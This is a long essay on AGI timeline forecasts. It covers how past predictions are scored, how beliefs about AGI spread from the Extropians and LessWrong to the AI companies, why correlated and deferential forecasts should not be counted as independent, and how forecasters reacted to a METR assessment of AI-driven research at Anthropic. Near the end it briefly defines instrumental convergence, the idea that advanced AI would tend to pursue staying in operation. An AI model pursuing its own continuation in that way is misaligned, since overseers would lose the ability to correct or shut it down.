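The reviews differ mainly in how they score a prediction that comes true late. The ledger counts it as a miss, which is right if the forecaster named a date, while Todd counts it as a small error. Amodei's prediction is an example, because AI was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic by May 2026, though that is one company and an unusually favourable one. Musk's prediction has fared worse, because even AGI still hadn't arrived by December 2026. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also too few to establish a success rate. Todd's scoring is more useful to somebody deciding how soon to prepare, because it distinguishes a forecast that comes true a year late from one that comes true decades late.

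When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. This is their most important prediction, and it remains open because the deadline doesn't pass until 2030.

### From test scores to takeoff

Nobody has yet scored a forecast of takeoff, because most of them start from an event that hasn't happened. The forecasts in these reviews all concern progress before AGI, so they bear on timelines far more than on takeoff speed. If researchers were off by 28 years about mathematics, their date for machines that do every task better than humans deserves much less trust than it had in 2023, and it's more likely to be too late than too early. The 10% probability they gave to vastly superhuman AI within two years of that point could be wrong in either direction.

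*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far, but this is little evidence for its distinctive claim that progress becomes drastically faster once AI takes over AI research. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario's first two years mostly describe rapid progress of a familiar kind, and a forecaster who had extended the faster trend from 2024 would have done about as well. The drastic acceleration isn't due to begin until 2027, which the authors considered the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

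There is also a selection problem. When progress beats expectations, whoever predicted the most progress scores best, whether they reasoned well or always predict the most. The same scoring method would have favoured pessimists between 2016 and 2022. Separating skill from temperament would require forecasters who did well in both periods, and the reviews cover too short a time to identify them.

The errors still weaken one common reason for dismissing a fast takeoff, which is that most experts think it unlikely. Many of these experts underestimated a trend already visible in the data, partly because they treated compound growth as linear. People who make that mistake about a steady trend would probably make a worse one about a trend that was speeding up. This is a reason to give less weight to the surveys' low estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff. It doesn't justify high estimates, and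 the returns ratio and the compute bottleneck remain just as uncertain.

The closest thing to a scored forecast about the feedback loop is Ryan Greenblatt's for 2026, which was well below METR's main estimate for Anthropic. This is another error on the slow side, and it concerns the quantity that matters most for takeoff, but the comparison covers only one company and one year, and METR's estimate is very uncertain. The large surveys all predate that estimate, and *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes individual forecasters reconsidering their dates since then. A monthly panel could now ask its members to predict what METR would find at Anthropic a year later. The result would arrive soon enough to show which members understand the loop, unlike survey forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

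## How beliefs about AGI spread among researchers

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, at least five well-known writers on AI announced that they now expected the decisive steps sooner. How much independent evidence their announcements provide depends on what each writer learned separately. Most of them belong to a community that discussed AGI for years before there was much evidence about it. Members and donors of that community helped start the leading AI companies.

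### From a mailing list to the AI companies

The Extropians mailing list began in the early 1990s for people who hoped that technology would free humans from limits such as ageing. Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote for it. In a 1998 debate there about the singularity, participants widely treated computers matching the brain's computing power as a critical threshold, as Moravec had. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. He first wanted it to bring about greater-than-human AI as soon as possible, but later decided that making such AI safe came first. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, with essays he had written for the blog where he debated Hanson.

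Shane Legg says he formed his forecast in about 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He already held it when he and Demis Hassabis, his co-founder at DeepMind, spoke at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010. Through the conference they met the investor Peter Thiel, who backed both the institute and, soon afterwards, DeepMind.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has often said that Yudkowsky's essays convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous. He later invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round.

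Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money or time, were slower to take AI risk seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012. In 2016 he explained publicly why he had changed his mind and now considered AI risk a priority. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to the foundation. Open Philanthropy's staff also produced two of the most influential quantitative models, in Cotra's biological anchors report and Davidson's report on takeoff speeds.

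Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts of his posts on AI. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wants companies to stop trying to build AGI, but he had taken part in the decision to start OpenAI himself.

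Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, drew much of their confidence from their own results. In 2020, several of them showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training computation grows. Money from effective altruists came later, including from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, who led the company's second funding round in 2022.

These records are good evidence of how money moved and how concern about dangerous AI passed from a few writers to people who could act on it. They contain much less evidence of how AGI timelines spread. Legg named the book behind his forecast, but nothing in this history shows that Altman or Amodei took a timeline from Yudkowsky, who has usually declined to give one.

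### Did the belief come before the evidence?

An essay on LessWrong argues that the old ideas matter more than people now admit. It uses the term "AI believers" for everyone, past or present, who expected human-level AI fairly soon and a transformed world soon after. The essay responds to a book review by the economist Kevin Bryan, who attributed AI researchers' conviction to two decades of breakthroughs. It argues that breakthroughs alone can't explain why believers expect AI to matter so much more than the internet did, or why they expect this within a few years, when good news might only have shortened an estimate from 40 years to 30.

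By one account, believers in AGI got their idea of how large the change would be from the singularity, an idea Good published in 1965 and Vinge had thought of independently as a teenager, around 1960. They got the expected date by extrapolating computing power until it matched the brain's. Interest faded in the 2000s, when processors stopped getting faster and AI had produced little, but nothing had contradicted the forecasts, which were for the 2020s. When language models arrived at about the right time, believers took them as confirmation.

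Some people who never held the old model reached the same view quickly, which would be surprising if this were the main cause. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and few respondents had thought much about the subject before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in 2026, after arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

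These people were all exposed to other people's views on AI. Patel had interviewed many believers, and by the time of the 2023 survey newspapers were publishing many warnings about AI. But they had all heard the idea before and changed their minds only once there were results, so the essay explains who held the belief in 2005 better than why it spread so widely after 2022.

Impressive AI arrived roughly when Moravec predicted, but this supports his forecast less than believers think. Computers matched his estimate of the brain's computing power long before 2020 without producing human-level AI, so the later progress did not come for the reason he gave.

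### Deference, and how to count forecasts

Deference means adopting a forecast because people one trusts hold it, without checking the argument. This is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. It becomes a problem when a reader counts those who deferred as separate sources.

If a reader gives a 20% chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027, and a report then presents a finding that is twice as likely if that forecast is true as if it is false, the reader's odds should double from 1:4 to 1:2, or about 33%. Ten forecasters then read the same report and announce shorter timelines. Because the announcements all rest on that one report, the reader's probability should stay at about 33%. If the reader instead treated each announcement as a new finding of the same strength, the odds would double ten more times, from 1:2 to 512:1, or more than 99%.

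Real forecasters add something of their own, if only by checking the arithmetic. A standard formula for how many independent forecasts n related ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. With a correlation of 0.9, ten forecasts are worth about 1.1 independent ones. With 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and even with 0.1 only 5.3.

An information cascade is an extreme case, in which people announce their conclusions one after another and each can see what the earlier ones concluded but not why. Suppose each person's own evidence is right two times out of three. One time in nine, the first two people both have misleading evidence and agree on the wrong answer. The third person then does best to follow them, whichever answer their own evidence supports, and so does everyone after that. A hundred people can therefore agree on something false even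 though most of them have evidence against it.

AI forecasters usually publish their reasons, so a full information cascade is unlikely. METR's assessment is a partial exception, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check that number, so they have to decide how far to trust METR on it.

Some forecasters openly defer to other researchers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed among their reasons for shorter timelines that company researchers they respect still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They gave this little weight because many other researchers expect it later. But they argued that it should count for something, since if nobody at the companies thought a milestone was reachable by 2029, that would be a good reason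 to doubt it. They are right, but the company researchers' views are weaker evidence if those researchers also read the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is a clearer example. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that he was already shortening his timelines when Patel published an interview with Paul Christiano, which added "further fuel". He says Christiano's words carry considerable weight because of his standing and his former government post. That is a fair reason to listen, but a third person who shortens their own timelines because of both Häggström and Christiano would be counting Christiano's view twice.

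The closest thing to an experiment is a survey by Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The survey covered risk, not timelines, and only 89 people, all of whom had chosen to attend, answered both times. Newcomers may have raised their estimates because they trusted the speakers or because the arguments were new to them, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

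### Who joins the field

A community can also come to agree without its members persuading one another, if the people who join already hold the view. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how this might happen with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. When this person later answers a survey as an expert at an AI company, they report a belief they formed years before they gained the expertise.

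Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They included forecasting because it also holds the community together. Forecasts give members a reason to choose certain careers, and some of those members then produce the next forecasts.

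*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, warns that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes that members be required to publish enough for outsiders to challenge their claims. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

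This is good evidence that selection happens, but not that it produces wrong forecasts. Oncologists also choose their field because they think cancer matters. To show that selection biases the dates, researchers would have to compare people's forecasts before they joined with those of similar people who didn't join. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest such a bias but don't measure it.

### Who gains from a short timeline

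In the LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) warns people reading METR's assessment that Anthropic is about to go public and so has an interest in appearing to make faster progress. The writer still concludes that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way, because a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false.

Funders also shape the field. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Bankman-Fried's Future Fund spent money in 2022 on organisations, research and media that strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on. An organisation set up to prepare for AGI will find it easier to raise money if AGI is close.

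Critics also have interests that may influence their views. Lambert (2026) argues in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI and that "fear sells". He recalls warnings from 2023 and 2024 whose main risks did not arrive when forecast. But Lambert has long worked on openly available models, and those warnings were an argument for restricting such models. Writers who have built an audience by doubting AI also have a reason not to change their minds.

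Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he called on AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although a company competing for investors might have preferred to find one.

### A scenario as a yardstick

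*AI 2027* spread its forecast in a memorable form, with dated milestones that AI researchers could compare with events. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. In November the AI Futures Project calculated that the acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz and Naam made the same comparison, though Naam thinks the scenario is badly wrong. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in effective altruism, made its video channel's first film about the scenario.

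A shared reference point makes disagreements easier to pin down, but it can also lead people to ask whether reality is ahead of or behind one particular scenario instead of whether that scenario is broadly right. Some effective altruists complain that a model built from guessed inputs can be worse than no model, because readers can mistake its precision for evidence. Titotal's critique of the timelines model lends that complaint some support. However, the scenario's assumptions were published, which allowed titotal to find the errors.

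### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The community's AGI dates have moved both earlier and later, which would not have happened if it only ever reinforced its own beliefs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought time horizons of eight hours by then. Horizons had instead doubled about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than before, and GPT-5 had brought no large jump, so he moved his forecast somewhat later. Kokotajlo put AGI at about 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and at about 2030 by late 2025.

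The AI Futures Project's forecasts use three milestones, which readers often confuse:

- An **automated coder** exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

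In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task suite, added three recent models and shortened their estimate of the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change of opinion alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. Most of the rest of the shift came from METR's measurements. They also mentioned revenue from coding agents, which was separate evidence that people found the tools useful.

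In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's November assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied.

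They supported the new dates with several calculations, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. One keeps only the old model's simulations that match METR's figures. Others extend the recent pace of progress, the speed-up that staff report, or Anthropic's chart of the share of its research done by AI. Their agreement is less reassuring than usual because nearly all of them start from data about one company, Anthropic. If its numbers are unusual or wrong, most of the methods will fail together.

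Patel (2026) followed three days later with *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worked with him on significant parts of the essay. Patel cites METR's assessment first, and also cites company figures. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. At Anthropic, Claude "led" more than 26% of research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

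AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel most. In about three years, AI had gone from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Patel argues that the same skill should be more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as answers, while AI companies mostly want whatever improves training, with or without a theory. He thinks many advances in AI come from persistence and from connecting known ideas, and he reports a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

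This is separate evidence, since the proofs don't depend on Anthropic's index or METR's judgement. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, but testing a training method can take a great deal.

Christiano's revision is harder to trace to a source. In 2018 he argued for a gradual takeoff, and in 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano heads, but that doesn't show he took METR's conclusions on trust. He may know more than METR published, or he may read the same evidence the same way.

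The table lists what each person offered as evidence.

| Date | Forecaster | Change | Evidence given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Somewhat later | Horizons growing only modestly faster, no jump with GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 1.5 years earlier | Mostly METR's time horizons |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Mostly METR's assessment of Anthropic |
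| 13 November | Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Mathematics, METR's assessment, company figures |
| 16 November | Christiano | One in three within a year | An overall judgement |
| 17 November | Häggström | Possibly months, not years | Recent events, Christiano's interview |
| 18 November | Davidson | Automated AI research sooner | METR's assessment |

The five November rows contain two substantial new pieces of public evidence, METR's assessment and the results in mathematics. They also include figures that companies published about themselves.

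Mowshowitz reads the month differently. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to respond, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a pace for months, and he asks what anyone had expected METR to find. On this view, METR mainly added credibility, because people who discounted a company's account of itself believed an outside group that had inspected the company's data. Such deference is reasonable, but the data were still Anthropic's. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

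### Those who were not persuaded

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo traced their disagreement to whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through many powers of ten with fixed computing power and data. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Their probabilities differ less than their dates, 2040 and 2027, suggest, and both thought even Erdil's figure was high enough to justify a serious plan.

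Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the assessment concerns the automation of AI research, not what follows from it. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this leads quickly to expertise in fields where data are slow to collect, and METR found nothing that should change their minds on that point.

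Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments faster than before. A company has good reason to do this when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The total benefit of AI must be larger, since GPT-5.2 was itself useful, but the implied speed-up is still far below the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff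 reported.

Others had stated their doubts before November. In September the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented on Anthropic's chart of automated research that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a process, speeding up progress or starting an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that AI already wrote nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they still needed engineers and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. Lambert quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years and complains of "bandwagoning" towards an imminent singularity. Ngo also predicts that people with short timelines will prove right about the direction but wrong about the facts.

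### Shared belief or shared evidence

Agreement within a community may mean that its members have looked at the same facts. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, takes this possibility seriously. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he cites the growth in time horizons, the mathematical proofs and the believers' forecasting record. A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, while superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad much later than it did. An account of how the belief spread can't by itself explain why believers kept predicting test results better than outsiders did.

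The reply works best for capabilities that somebody has measured. People with the same evidence disagree about capabilities further in the future. Lambert describes a discussion between three AI researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, whose technical claims he largely agreed with. According to a summary he had an AI model prepare, Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts in all computer-based work in three to four years, and O'Neill in five to ten. Schulman expected a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity in about two years, and O'Neill again in five to ten. The evidence alone evidently doesn't settle the date, so temperament, trust and the people researchers spend time with may also shape their forecasts.

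Sceptics are open to the same influences. Tadepalli calls the recent revisions suspiciously asymmetric, but many sceptics' forecasts have hardly moved through several years of surprises. Naam's and Tadepalli's critiques of the benchmark trends appeared a day apart and rely on the same OpenAI post and Google's documentation for Gemini 4, so they are not fully independent either. Sceptical writers were still citing the AAAI's survey of researchers more than a year after it came out, but these repeated citations add no evidence beyond the original answers.

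People who find talk of an intelligence explosion absurd are unlikely to spend years studying it, and may never meet the best arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. This suggests that many experts had never come across the believers' case, rather than having weighed and rejected it, though not knowing a term doesn't make a forecast wrong.
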